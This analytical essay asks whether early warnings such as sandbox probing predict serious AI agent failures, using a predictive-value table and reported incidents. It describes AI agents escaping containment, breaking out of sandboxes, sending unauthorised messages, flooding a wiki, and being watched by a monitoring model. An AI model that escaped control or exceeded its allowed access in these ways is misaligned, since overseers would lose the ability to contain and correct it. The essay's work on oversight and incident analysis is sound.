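Hindsight makes this pattern look clearer than it was. Investigators started from the breach and worked backwards, so they were bound to find steps that led to it. A similar investigation of a project where nothing went wrong might also find failed attempts and stray messages, but nobody has much reason to do one. In May, a note asking for a missing file was not an obvious step towards a break-in, but a security team would recognise the administrator control in June as dangerous without knowing what came next.

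There are also very few cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have described in some detail what preceded their incidents. Google has also disclosed incidents, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions one at Meta. The Google and Meta incidents would be useful comparisons only if they had timelines as detailed as OpenAI's.

Even OpenAI's public list of incidents was incomplete for some time. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged not having disclosed the episode. Failed attempts inside a sandbox are even less likely to become public.

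### The missing comparison

To measure how well warnings predict serious failures, someone has to count the warnings that led to nothing. Take one research project over three months as the unit, and say that it had a warning if its agents tried to get round the limits of their sandbox. Every project then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Serious failure followed | No serious failure followed |
|---|---|---|
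| Warning | $a$: OpenAI's July breach | $b$: no published count |
| No warning | $c$: Anthropic's break-ins, if milder behaviour in other models doesn't count as a warning | $d$: no published count, but presumably most projects |

The predictive value of a warning is the share of projects with a warning that went on to have a serious failure:

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 1, the predictive value is 50% when $b$ is 1, 1% when $b$ is 99, and 0.1% when $b$ is 999. The public evidence is consistent with all three values.

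Investigations of serious failures can provide only $a$, the number of failures that had a warning, and $c$, the number that did not. The share of failures that had a warning is therefore $a/(a+c)$. Even if that share were 100%, the predictive value, which is the share of warnings followed by a serious failure, could still be 0.1%.

A broader definition of a warning doesn't solve this. If the price-fixing and the search for credentials count as warnings, Anthropic's break-ins move from $c$ to $a$. But every other project whose models showed mild misbehaviour then moves from $d$ to $b$, and there may be many of those.

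The value of $d$ matters too, because a warning is informative only if failures are more common after it than without it. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 99, so 1% of warnings precede a failure. If $c$ is 1 and $d$ is 9,999, only 0.01% of projects without a warning fail, so the risk is 100 times as high after a warning. If $d$ is only 99, the risk is 1% with or without a warning, so the warning is uninformative.

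A few examples for cell $b$ are public. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that was built to work autonomously for very long periods and behaved in unwanted ways during limited use. OpenAI paused access, created new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a different internal model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models.

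A complete count would also be hard to interpret because, as in other industries, a real warning can look like a false alarm when people acted on it. If the on-call staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, the breach might never have happened, and that warning would now be in cell $b$ too. Any count should therefore record what people did after each warning and, where possible, a resampled estimate of the chance of harm.

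OpenAI could probably fill in much of the table already. It has searched millions of past runs for misaligned behaviour, and it has published graphs of how probing and unauthorised messages changed during training that contributed to the July model. It could publish the same graphs for models that never broke into anything. A rise in probing would be worth watching for if it appeared only in the July model, but it would be a poor warning sign if it were just as steep in the others. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes another possible source, a monitor that reviews tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal coding agents, though behaviour in coding work may not be a good guide to behaviour in hacking evaluations.

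Responders don't need to know an alert's exact predictive value to make a good decision. Suppose that pausing an evaluation costs $100,000 and would prevent a breach that costs $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 0.5%, or one in 200. OpenAI has since adopted a similarly cautious rule for its most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, the on-call staff had already established that the activity was real.
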